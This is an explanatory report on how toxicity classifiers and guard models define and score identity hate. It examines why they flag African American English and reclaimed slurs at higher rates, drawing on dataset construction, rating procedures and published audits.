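# Identity hate labels in toxicity classifiers: what they measure and how often they fire on different dialects

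## The identity hate label and the dialects it is compared on

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text for abusive content. Websites use these classifiers to hold back or remove comments, and researchers use them to measure abuse in collections too large for people to read. Most give each text a separate score for each of several labels, such as threat, insult and obscenity. The identity hate label covers hostility towards people because of their race, religion, sexuality or other group identity. Depending on the system, it is called identity_hate, identity attack or hate.

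Some classifiers give much higher identity hate scores to African American English (AAE), a family of US English varieties common among Black Americans, than to other American English. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that one classifier's average score for AAE was 8.8 times its average for other American English. Mistakenly high scores can silence the people the label is meant to protect.

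### From rated comments to scores and flags

To build a classifier, a company collects comments, often more than a hundred thousand, and has raters judge whether each one is toxic, is an insult, or attacks someone's identity. Several raters may judge the same comment. The company then reduces their answers to a yes or no, or keeps the share who said yes. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives an example in which 7 of 10 raters call a comment toxic, and a system might then predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic.

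Next, in training, the program reads a comment and produces a score for each label. A training procedure compares those scores with the raters' answers and adjusts the program slightly to shrink the difference, then repeats this across the whole collection. Nobody writes a rule defining an insult. Most of the trouble with dialect arises because any wording that tends to go along with a "yes" from the raters can raise the score, whether or not it was the reason they said yes.

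The finished program has one output per label. Toxic-bert, the open classifier that Ghimire audited, applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to each raw output z separately to get a score between 0 and 1, so the scores need not add up to 1. A comment can score high for insult and near zero for identity hate, or high for both.

A text is flagged if it scores above a chosen threshold, and the flag rate is the share of texts in a set that are flagged. The website's operator decides what happens after a flag, such as deletion, a warning or a place in a moderator's queue. Lowering the threshold flags more abuse but also more harmless text.

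The technology company Unitary reports in *How well can we detoxify comments online?* that one of its classifiers gave the sentence "I am tired of writing this essay" a toxicity score of 0.05%, or 0.0005. This is far below 0.7, a common threshold that a reply on the GitHub page for Unitary's software suggests as a starting point, so the sentence is not flagged. Adding "stupid" before "essay" raises the score to 99.70%, enough to be flagged at practically any threshold, although the sentence still insults nobody. These scores are for general toxicity. The classifier produces the identity hate score by the same steps, through a separate output.

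Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reject reading a score as a probability. They point out that Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the best-known classifier, normalised its scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, which is unlike any real website. Jigsaw encouraged the probability reading by stating in its documentation, in a passage quoted in the same GitHub discussion, that a score of 0.8 indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic.

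Suppose a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic, in a set split evenly between toxic and non-toxic comments. In a collection where only 9.6% of comments are toxic (the share in one set of Wikipedia comments), the same evidence gives odds of 4 × 9.6/90.4, about 0.42 to 1, or a probability of roughly 30%. The probability is even lower for anything rarer. A flag rate therefore depends on the classifier, the threshold and the set of texts, and is not an estimate of how much of the text is hateful.

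### The main instruments

Much of the research rests on two collections of rated comments that Jigsaw published. The older one holds comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Jigsaw released it in 2018 for a machine-learning competition on Kaggle. Each comment has a yes or no for each of six labels: toxic, severe_toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity_hate. A comment can have several labels or none.

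The newer collection is Civil Comments. According to the data catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, these comments appeared on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, through a commenting plugin whose makers left an open archive when they shut it down. Jigsaw added the labels. The training portion has 1.8 million comments, and here identity_attack is a value between 0 and 1. The first comment listed in Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* praises somebody's idea. Four raters judged its toxicity, and it has a zero under every abuse label. For some comments, separate columns record whether the text mentions groups such as Black, Muslim or gay people, which lets researchers separate mentioning a group from attacking it.

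Unitary used both collections to build Detoxify, a free software package with three classifiers. It trained the "original" model, also known as toxic-bert, on the 2018 Wikipedia comments, the "unbiased" model on Civil Comments, and the "multilingual" model on both. On the model page for *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, Unitary warns that comments containing swearing or insults will probably score as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, and that this could disadvantage already vulnerable minority groups.

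Perspective API, Jigsaw's own classifier, reached far more people. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free online service. Websites sent it comments and received a toxicity score for each, plus scores for identity attack and other attributes on request. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports over 1,000 partners, including the New York Times, and almost two billion uses a day. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind later versions. The model processes text as bytes rather than using a fixed vocabulary, which helps with misspellings and disguised words. It was trained on 38 million rated records, most of them English.

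Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and two of their criticisms of it matter for comparing dialects. First, Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, so two audits a year apart may have tested different classifiers. In one case they cite, rescoring a standard test set with a later version cut the number of texts labelled toxic by 49%. Second, Jigsaw disclosed very little about its raters, so outsiders could measure a gap between dialects but could not tell whether it came from who the raters were, what instructions they had, or which comments they saw.

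Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers will still be able to study it to some extent.

Guard models, which are language models built to judge whether a text breaks a written safety policy, are taking its place. Anyone can download the weights of two of them, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The operator of a guard model can define identity hate in words and change the definition later, whereas with an older classifier, the raters' answers fixed the definition before the classifier ran. Some websites are skipping specialised tools. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have told Perspective users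 to switch to general-purpose language models.

### African American English and reclaimed slurs

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region or social group, with its own pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. Each dialect has rules that its speakers follow and can break, so linguists do not treat dialects as failed attempts at the standard language. African American English (AAE) is a clear example of such a dialect. Some African Americans grow up speaking it and others learn it as a second variety, according to APiCS's *Survey chapter*, part of an atlas of contact languages. AAE varies somewhat from Louisiana to Appalachia but has a common core. Many Black Americans do not speak it, and some people who are not Black do.

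The feature that comes up most often in work on classifiers is the missing "is", as in "She at the library studying." *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a resource from ORAAL at the University of Oregon, explains that this omission follows a rule. Speakers can drop "is" and "are" but not "am", so "I coming over" is as wrong in AAE as in other dialects. AAE also has a habitual "be", so "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, not that she is singing now. Other American English needs an extra word, such as "usually", to make this distinction. AAE speakers also use multiple negatives, as in "I ain't never had no money", but so do speakers of many other American dialects.

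These features are uncommon even in a collection of tweets selected for AAE. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, ran automatic detectors over about 133,000 sentences from tweets that a statistical method had linked to AAE. They found about 255 cases of missing "is" or "are" per 10,000 sentences, and about 44 of habitual "be".

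In short texts, spelling and vocabulary probably do more to mark the dialect. Dorn et al. (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, searched tweets for spellings such as "iont" (I don't) and "talmbout" (talking about). Other AAE words have spread so widely that they no longer mark a dialect. The linguist Sonja Lanehart gave "hip", "cool" and "woke" as examples in an interview for Red River Radio's *New Oxford dictionary will document the lexicon of African American English* (2022).

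Researchers usually compare AAE with white-aligned English, meaning text whose words resemble those used in mostly white parts of the United States. Some call it Standard American English, but the two terms are not quite equivalent, since many white Americans don't write in standard English.

Reclaimed slurs are vocabulary, but they need separate treatment. A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it targets use it among themselves to express pride or closeness. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of three communities, gives as examples the n-word in Black communities, the f-word in LGBTQIA+ communities and the b-word in women's communities. Reclaiming is never unanimous within a community. People of all genders now use the b-word, both warmly and hatefully, while the n-word remains taboo in professional and much social life.

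Websites sent Perspective only a short text, with no information about the speaker or the listener. The same words therefore got the same score whether a friend or a harasser had written them, though a reader who knows both people can usually tell a greeting from an attack.

### Hostility, mention and manner of speech

The identity hate label is meant to measure only hostility toward a group, but a classifier may also give a text a high score because the text mentions a group or is written the way a group speaks.

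The best-documented errors involve sentences that only mention an identity. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw noticed that early classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". Members of the public found the same problem in Perspective in 2017, when "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%.

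Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to the training comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic Wikipedia comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. Their test comments were 9.6% toxic. If the training comments were similar, Bayes' rule gives a comment containing "gay" about a 58% chance of being toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). For "black", which appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, the same calculation gives 11%, close to the overall rate of 9.6%. The classifier had learned a real pattern in its data, but that pattern didn't help it judge whether a gay man introducing himself was being abusive.

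To fix this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly to the training data. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences made by putting different identity terms into the same templates. The differences between terms in the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flagged, shrank by about 29% in total. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not help. The classifier still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as before.

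All of this concerns general toxicity. The identity hate label is probably more prone to the same error, because people who attack a group usually name it.

Sensitivity to mentions persisted after those early models. Ghimire gave toxic-bert the sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" and got a toxicity score of 0.68. With "Muslim" in place of "Christian", the score was 0.90. One pair of sentences is thin evidence of how the classifier behaves in general, but it shows how a threshold can turn a difference in scores into a difference in treatment. A website using a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the "Muslim" version.

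Manner of speech is a different problem. "She at the library studying" is not hostile and names no group. If a classifier scores it higher than "She is at the library studying", the missing "is" must be the cause, and adding harmless sentences about gay people or Muslims to the training data would not obviously correct that. Ghimire's explanation is that AAE is rare in the training comments, so the model learns to associate it with abuse, which is also rare. This is a conjecture, and it is incomplete because rarity alone does not explain why scores would go up rather than down. Something in the comments or the raters' answers would also have to link the dialect to abuse.

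Real tweets are messier than these test sentences. When one friend greets another with the n-word, the greeting contains a word for a group, used the way some members of that group talk, and no hostility. The classifier returns a single score, which doesn't show whether it reacted to the word or the way it was used.

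## What the written definitions count as identity hate

A high identity hate score for a friendly greeting is a mistake only if the label isn't meant to cover that greeting. Most written definitions exclude it, but they differ on whether a slur alone counts as hate and on which groups are covered. Some schemes also require a choice between "hateful" and "offensive", which can change the results of a comparison between dialects even when everyone agrees on what hate is.

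### Jigsaw's labels

The identity_hate label used to train toxic-bert comes without a definition. The Hugging Face page for Jigsaw's 2018 Wikipedia comments lists it only as 0 or 1. TensorFlow's page for a copy of the same data, *wikipedia_toxicity_subtypes*, renames the label identity_attack and adds that a 1 means most raters assigned it. Hugging Face's page for Civil Comments doesn't define identity_attack either. It describes the label as a value between "non-identity_hate" and "identity_hate", so the two names seem to mean the same thing.

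The best source for the actual wording is a later study by researchers at Google and Jigsaw, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022). It defines identity attack, one of the attributes Perspective scores, as "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity". Raters in the study read a longer definition, which covers negative, discriminatory or hateful comments against a group of people. That version lists race, ethnicity, religion, gender, nationality, citizenship, disability, age and sexual orientation, and says the list is incomplete. The study took its template from earlier work, so the 2018 raters probably read similar, though not necessarily identical, wording.

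Both versions require a target, and a slur alone does not supply one. But they require little hostility, because a comment only has to be "negative." "Catholics have too much influence on this school board" is negative about a religious group, so a rater could reasonably answer yes even though few people would call it hate.

The template has separate questions for swearing, insults and threats. Raters who are unsure whether a comment is an insult are told to lean towards "yes" or "not sure". The identity question has no such instruction, so raters should be somewhat more likely to label a doubtful comment an insult than an identity attack.

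Definitions also change when other people reuse the data. Hugging Face's *task325 jigsaw classification identity attack*, an exercise built from Jigsaw-labelled comments, broadens identity attack to anything rude or disrespectful about someone's identity and counts appearance as part of identity, so calling a stranger ugly would qualify. That wording is not Jigsaw's, so a model trained on the exercise would learn Jigsaw's labels paired with someone else's definition.

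### Three collections of tweets

Much of the research on dialect uses classifiers trained on tweets, and the three best-known collections define hate in quite different ways.

For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) manually searched for slurs and other terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. From the results they picked 17 search terms, including the n-word, "islam terrorism" and "MKR", the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. They retrieved 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and the rest as neither. All the racist tweets came from nine accounts, and many were about Islam or Judaism. A classifier trained on them therefore learns the habits of those nine users as well as general features of racism.

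Waseem and Hovy list eleven criteria, and a tweet has to meet only one to fit their definition. The first is that it uses a sexist or racial slur. Most of the others concern the treatment of minorities, such as attacking, silencing or negatively stereotyping them, or criticising them without a well-founded argument. Taken literally, the first criterion covers every use of the n-word, regardless of who says it or why. Waseem and Hovy do not seem to have intended this, since they also write that their collection includes harmless tweets containing clearly offensive words, but their criteria include no rule for telling those tweets apart.

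In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) criticise earlier work, including Waseem and Hovy's, for mixing up hate speech with offensive language. They define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. They exclude some African Americans' everyday use of the n-word with an -a ending, people quoting rap lyrics, and teenagers using homophobic slurs while playing video games. The last exclusion is debatable, because a teenager who shouts such a slur at an opponent is usually not a gay person reclaiming it, and the slur insults the opponent only because it demeans gay people.

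Davidson and colleagues took a list of words and phrases from Hatebase, a website where internet users report hateful language, and found 33,458 Twitter users who had used them. They downloaded 85.4 million tweets from those users' timelines and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three raters labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers told them to consider context and not to treat a word as proof of hate. The majority chose hate speech for only 5% of the tweets and offensive for 76%. Since every tweet in the sample contains a listed term, these shares are a poor estimate for Twitter as a whole.

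Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, relied less on word lists. They gathered 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and chose 80,000 for labelling. They drew about 70,000 of these at random. The other 10,000 contained at least one offensive word and had strongly negative sentiment according to an automatic tool.

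Before the main round, Founta and colleagues tested seven labels on 300 tweets and let raters pick several kinds of abuse for one tweet. Raters kept confusing "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", so the researchers merged the three into "abusive". They dropped "cyberbullying", which hardly anyone chose. They kept "hateful" as a separate label, partly because its definition names the protected groups. That definition is close to Davidson's, but it adds individual targets and attributes such as race, religion, sexual orientation, disability and gender.

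The "abusive" label is much broader. It covers strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language that uses profanity, and the language may only "show intense emotion". It doesn't have to target anyone, so somebody swearing with joy over a football result could qualify. A difference between dialects in how often text is labeled "abusive" is therefore closer to a result about general toxicity than to one about identity hate.

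### Guard models and OpenAI's moderation model

In newer systems, the definition is part of a written policy. Microsoft's page for Meta's guard model, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, defines its hate category as responses that "demean or dehumanize people" because of characteristics such as race, religion, caste, sexual orientation, gender identity or serious disease. NVIDIA lists the same core wording for Llama Guard 4. This wording is narrower than "hateful toward people", which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* used for Llama Guard 2, because someone can be hateful towards a group without denying its members' humanity. However, "demean" is still a broad term.

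The policy refers to "responses" because Meta wrote these categories to judge what a chatbot produces. A chatbot doesn't belong to an ethnic group or greet friends, which may be why the policy doesn't mention who is speaking. A website that uses Llama Guard on its members' posts is applying rules written for chatbots to people.

The default prompt on Meta's newer page lists only short category names, so its entire hate policy is the word "Hate". An operator can insert a full description, which could in principle exempt reclaimed slurs, but only testing would show whether the model follows it.

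OpenAI's moderation model is a standalone classifier that returns a flag and a score for each category. OpenAI's *Create moderation* defines hate as content that expresses or encourages hatred of people because of their caste, disability, ethnicity, gender, nationality, race, religion or sexual orientation. It classifies such content about any other group as harassment, and gives chess players as an example. The current guide, OpenAI's *Moderation*, uses the model name omni-moderation-latest. That name does not identify a specific version, so an auditor who records only the name may have the same trouble repeating tests as users of Perspective.

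ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, takes a written policy and a text and returns the probability that the text violates the policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of how moderation systems treat reclaimed slurs, reports that ShieldGemma's hate policy forbids content targeting identity or protected attributes, with racial slurs as an example, but permits positive references to a protected group. Neither clause clearly covers a friendly use of the n-word.

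### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Must the text attack someone? | Which identities count? | Does the speaker's identity matter? | Are quotation and in-group use exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity_hate in the 2018 Wikipedia data (Jigsaw) | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| Identity attack (Goyal and colleagues) | Yes, though "negative" is enough | Open list, including age | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
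| Racism and sexism (Waseem and Hovy) | No, a racial or sexist slur is enough | Mainly minorities | Not mentioned | No exemption |
| Hate speech (Davidson and colleagues) | Yes | Any "targeted group" | Yes, through the examples | In-group use and rap lyrics, through the examples |
| Hateful (Founta and colleagues) | Yes | Open list | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Hate in Llama Guard 3 (Microsoft) | Yes, it must demean or dehumanise | Closed list of 11 characteristics | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
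| Hate in OpenAI's model (OpenAI) | Yes | Closed list of 8 characteristics | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Hate in ShieldGemma (Chance and Chang) | Unclear, since the policy names slurs | Protected attributes | Not mentioned | Only positive references to a group |

### Two sentences under each definition

"My n***a got the job, so proud of him" is a friendly sentence, and "Black people should not be allowed to live on this street" is a hostile one.

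The hostile sentence is easy to classify as identity hate, even though it contains no slur or swear word. It is an identity attack in Goyal's template because it is discriminatory and aimed at a racial group. It attacks a minority, as Waseem and Hovy's second criterion requires. It also insults members of a targeted group, which meets Davidson's and Founta's definitions, and promotes discrimination, which ShieldGemma's policy forbids. OpenAI's definition covers it as hate based on race. Llama Guard's definition fits least directly, because the sentence calls for excluding Black people and does not describe them as inferior, but it would be odd to argue that it does not demean them.

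None of these definitions counts the friendly sentence as identity hate, but raters could still give it other labels. Under Goyal's wording it is not an identity attack, because it is not negative about anyone, though a rater might well label it as profanity separately. Davidson's definition excludes it almost explicitly, so it would be "offensive" or "neither", depending on whether a rater finds the word offensive when a friend uses it. Under Founta's scheme it is not hateful, but a rater who counts the n-word as profanity could call it abusive, because it expresses pride, which is an intense emotion.

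The sentence is not hate under OpenAI's definition or Llama Guard's. Chance and Chang also read Llama Guard's policy as allowing slurs that group members use among themselves, because such use does not demean or dehumanise. The sentence is racist under Waseem and Hovy's first criterion. It could count as hate or not under ShieldGemma's policy, depending on whether the ban on slurs or the allowance for positive references takes priority.

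The definitions also differ when the group in the hostile sentence changes. With "old people", the sentence is still an identity attack for Goyal's raters, but the lists for Llama Guard and OpenAI don't include age. With "white people", it no longer attacks a minority, so most of Waseem and Hovy's criteria don't apply, but OpenAI's definition still covers it. With "chess players", it is harassment for OpenAI and could be hate speech under Davidson's definition, which doesn't limit the kinds of group. These differences matter more for comparing overall hate rates from two systems than for the n-word, since all the definitions cover race.

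### Overlapping and exclusive labels

In Jigsaw's data, a comment can be obscene, an insult and identity hate at once. Davidson's and Founta's final data have only one label per tweet, so a tweet labeled offensive or abusive cannot also count as hate.

This is a problem with Founta's definitions because a racist tweet full of swearing fits both "hateful" and "abusive", and neither label takes priority. If three of five raters choose abusive and two choose hateful, the tweet is labeled abusive, and the label doesn't record the two votes for hateful. The two labels may have competed for votes in Founta and colleagues' own tests. On the same 300 tweets, the correlation between votes for abusive and hateful was about −0.10 with seven labels and about −0.38 after the merger into four, though some of that change may reflect the broader meaning of "abusive". Davidson's labels, as written, have a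 clearer order of priority. The middle one is "offensive but not hate speech", so a tweet that is both offensive and hateful should be labeled hate speech.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 tweets in AAE and 1,000 in white-aligned English, and each set contains 20 hostile tweets about a group. Swearing appears in 12 of the hostile AAE tweets and 4 of the hostile white-aligned English tweets, and raters label hostile tweets with swearing "abusive". If a tweet can have both the "abusive" and "hate" labels, the hate rate is 2% in both sets. If raters must choose one, the rate is 0.8% for AAE and 1.6% for white-aligned English, so AAE looks half as hateful even though both sets contain the same number of hostile tweets.

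Exclusive labels can also hide a classifier's mistakes. If 100 friendly AAE tweets each score 0.75 for hate and 0.90 for offensive, a classifier with overlapping labels and a threshold of 0.7 wrongly labels all 100 as hate. Davidson and colleagues' classifier gives each tweet only its most probable label, so it would label all 100 as offensive and none as hate. An auditor who checked only the hate label would find no errors, but a website that removes offensive posts would still delete all 100 tweets.

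Even when a classifier has separate labels for hate speech and offensive language, its mistaken hate labels can outnumber the correct ones if offensive tweets are much more common. Davidson and colleagues report that their classifier found 61% of the hate speech and wrongly gave the hate label to about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 tweets in their sample, that comes to roughly 31 correct hate labels, 38 mistakes from the offensive class and 3 from the harmless one. So more than half of the tweets labeled as hate belong to another class, mostly the offensive one. If one dialect has more tweets that raters call offensive, it will also tend to get more mistaken hate labels, even if it contains no more hate speech.

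For these reasons, a dialect gap found with one scheme can't be assumed to hold for the other. An audit that uses exclusive labels should at least report results for the offensive or abusive class alongside those for the hate class.

### What the wording leaves out

As worded, nearly all these labels measure hostility towards people because of a group they belong to. None of them counts grammar or spelling that reflects pronunciation, so a high identity hate score for "She at the library studying" is an error under every written definition. The definitions differ on the n-word. A classifier that flags every use of it follows Waseem and Hovy's first criterion but violates Davidson's definition.

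Only Davidson's examples cover who is speaking, and they are hard to use because a rater who sees one tweet has to guess whether its author is Black. The definitions cover quotation even less. A person who reports "he called me a n****r on the bus" is describing an attack, but a rater using OpenAI's or Founta's wording has to decide whether repeating hateful words counts as expressing hate.

Dialect comes up only once, in Goyal and colleagues' template. Raters can tick a box for text that is in a foreign language or otherwise incomprehensible, and the template gives gibberish and "different dialect" as examples. The box helps when raters know they don't understand a comment, but a rater who confidently misreads an AAE comment has no reason to tick it, and nothing in the template would alert them to the mistake.

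## How raters apply the label

A classifier learns from raters' answers, not from the definition they used. If raters label a friendly greeting as an attack, the classifier learns to do the same, even if the instructions were carefully worded.

### From votes to a label

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Jigsaw labelled Civil Comments. Each rater read a comment and chose "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", then answered questions about subtypes of toxicity such as identity attack. For about 450,000 comments, raters also marked which groups on a list each comment mentioned.

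Raters usually know nothing about the author. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) notes that the people who labelled Perspective's training data saw only the text.

Jigsaw showed each comment in Civil Comments to 3 to 10 raters, according to VentureBeat, though it showed some to as many as thousands. It stored each label as a fraction. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) explains that the toxicity value is the share of raters who chose "Toxic" or "Very Toxic", so "Hard to Say" counts the same as "Not Toxic". The identity attack value is the share who answered yes to the question about identity attacks.

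Many researchers turn these fractions back into a yes or no with a cutoff of 0.5, but they differ on how to count an even split. *Empirical Analysis* counts a toxicity value of exactly 0.5 as a yes, while Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, require more than 0.5. A comment that two of four raters call an identity attack is a positive example under the first rule and a negative example under the second.

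The cutoff that turns raters' votes into a yes or no label also discards minority opinions. Suppose ten raters read a comment and three call it an identity attack. A classifier trained on the fraction of raters who said yes learns to score similar comments near 0.3, while one trained on yes or no labels learns to score them near 0, as if all ten raters had said no. The 2018 Wikipedia data used to train toxic-bert has only the yes or no labels.

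Collections with exclusive labels need a different rule, because three raters can choose three different labels. When Sap and colleagues reused Davidson's tweets, they took the label with the most votes and dropped the tweets that ended in a tie. Those are presumably some of the hardest cases, so the classifier is trained on fewer hard examples.

The votes can also be wrong. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) trained several classifiers on the Wikipedia comments and read 200 comments that the classifiers had marked toxic but the raters had not. They thought 53% of these met Jigsaw's definition of toxic. They also read 200 that the raters had marked toxic but the classifiers had not, and thought 23% of those did not meet it. For the hate speech label in Davidson's tweets, they questioned only about 10% of the labels in each kind of disagreement.

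These percentages overstate how often raters go wrong, because comments on which raters and classifiers disagree are more likely than most to be mislabeled. Still, 53% is high enough that an apparent error by a classifier trained on this data may well be the raters' error. That figure is for general toxicity, and van Aken and colleagues did not run the same check on the identity hate label.

### Few examples to learn from

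Raters gave the identity hate label to 2,117 of the 223,549 comments in the Wikipedia data (0.95%), according to van Aken and colleagues. In Civil Comments, Duchêne and colleagues count 14,761 identity attacks among 1,999,516 comments (0.74%). *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) reports 664 in a validation set of 97,320 comments (0.68%). General toxicity is roughly ten times as common, at 9.6% in the Wikipedia data and 8.0% in Civil Comments.

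A classifier that scored every Wikipedia comment 0 for identity hate would be right 99% of the time, so early in training a classifier can keep its error low without learning to recognize identity hate. Training procedures usually adjust a classifier after each small batch of comments. Duchêne and colleagues used batches of 32 for most of their models. At the natural rate of identity attacks in Civil Comments, about 79% of batches that size would contain none.

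The 2,117 Wikipedia comments presumably include attacks on religions, nationalities, races and sexual orientations, some with slurs and some without, so there may be only a few hundred examples, or fewer, for any one group. A classifier can't learn much about the difference between hostile and friendly uses of a word from so few examples, but it can easily learn that the word tends to appear in comments labeled as identity hate.

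Raters' mistakes also affect a rare label more. If raters had wrongly marked 100 of those 2,117 comments, the mistakes would make up 0.04% of the collection but almost 5% of the examples of identity hate the classifier learns from. If many of the 100 were friendly comments in AAE, the training data might contain hardly any other AAE comments to offset them.

Sap and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which gives every word a weight for each label, on Founta's collection of tweets. The words with the greatest weight for "hateful" were the singular and plural of the n-word with an -a ending. In Davidson's collection, the words with the greatest weight for "hate speech" were mostly other slurs, including the n-word with an -er ending. This fits the two definitions, since only Davidson's makes an exception for the -a form. A word's weight shows how much the classifier relies on it, not what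 share of the tweets containing it raters called hateful.

Because abusive comments are rare, developers often increase their share of the training data. Duchêne and colleagues kept every comment with an abuse label but only a tenth of those without one. Half of their 310,000 training comments were then abusive, and the share of identity attacks rose from under 1% to about 4%. They also gave more weight to errors on abusive comments when training some of their models.

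These methods find more abuse but also raise more false alarms. On a test set with the natural mix of comments, one of the models found 89% of the abuse across six labels, but only 38% of its positive labels were correct. With the heavier weighting, the same type of model found 92%, and 33% of its positive labels were correct. The six labels include toxicity and insult as well as identity attack, so the precision for identity attack alone could be higher or lower.

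*Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021), a study of children's exposure to abusive comments on YouTube, reports separate figures for identity hate. Its classifier used a threshold of 0.14, far below the 0.7 that websites might use for toxicity. At that threshold, it flagged 74% of identity hate and 2% of other comments. If 1% of comments are identity hate, then out of 10,000 comments it would flag 74 of the 100 hateful ones and 198 of the 9,900 others, so only 27% of its flags would be correct. It would flag 2.7% of all comments, close to the 3% it flagged on YouTube.

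### Raters from the groups under attack

Goyal and colleagues compared three pools of American raters, who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither. The African American and LGBTQ pools each marked slightly more identity attacks than the third pool. If outsiders mistook in-group speech for hate, raters from those groups would presumably use the identity hate label less.

All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. Goyal and colleagues chose 8,500 that mentioned African Americans, 8,500 that mentioned LGBTQ people, and 8,500 that mentioned neither. Five raters from each pool judged every comment, for 15 ratings per comment and 382,500 in total. To limit how much abuse the raters had to read, the researchers drew only 30% of the sample from comments with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.6.

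A contractor recruited raters aged 18 to 35 and tested them with 50 screening questions. Candidates saw an explanation after each wrong answer and needed 75% to qualify. The questions left out ambiguous examples about the two groups to avoid teaching raters a "right" answer for them. Even so, training everyone on the same answer key probably made the three rater pools more alike than random samples of people would be.

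For each label, the table gives the "neither" pool's odds of applying the label to a comment, divided by each other pool's odds. A value below 1 means the "neither" pool was less likely than the other pool to apply the label.

| Label | Compared with the African American pool | Compared with the LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Toxicity | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
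| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

The differences for identity attack are small. The "neither" pool's odds of applying the label were 0.942 times those of the African American pool (95% confidence interval 0.923 to 0.962). If African American raters marked 10% of comments as identity attacks, the "neither" pool would mark about 9.5%. If the LGBTQ pool marked 10%, the "neither" pool would mark about 9.1%. Even differences this small are statistically significant with so many ratings, but the confidence interval may be too narrow because the analysis doesn't seem to allow fully for the same people rating many comments.

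The identity attack result doesn't hold for the other labels. African American raters were no more likely than the "neither" pool to call a comment toxic, and slightly less likely to call it an insult. From toxicity ratings alone, researchers would have concluded that African American raters judge these comments much as others do.

The pools also disagreed more over particular comments than their small average differences suggest. For 5.7% of comments, the African American pool's average identity attack rating differed from the "neither" pool's by at least one point on a three-point scale. For the LGBTQ pool, the figure was 6.2%. These disagreements went in both directions about equally often, so they mostly cancelled out in the overall averages.

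Two of Goyal and colleagues' examples suggest why the rater pools disagreed about toxicity. One commenter remarked sarcastically that a man was not "brown enough" to be called a terrorist. All five raters in the "neither" pool called the comment toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another commenter complained that a news story failed to mention that a killer was Black and his victims white. All five African American raters called that comment toxic, and nobody in the "neither" pool did. The "neither" pool seems to have objected to open talk about racial double standards but missed an insinuation about Black people. Both comments come from the 100 with the widest disagreement, so they are not typical.

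Goyal and colleagues also trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's ratings and compared the three by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. On Civil Comments, the classifier trained on the African American pool's ratings scored highest (0.914), followed by those for the "neither" pool (0.903) and the LGBTQ pool (0.869). The order reversed on HateCheck, a separate test set for hate speech classifiers, with the LGBTQ pool first (0.792), then "neither" (0.746) and the African American pool (0.709). Recruiting raters from one targeted group evidently doesn't improve a classifier on every test. Scores on Civil Comments also depend on agreement with that collection's original raters, whom Jigsaw did not select by identity.

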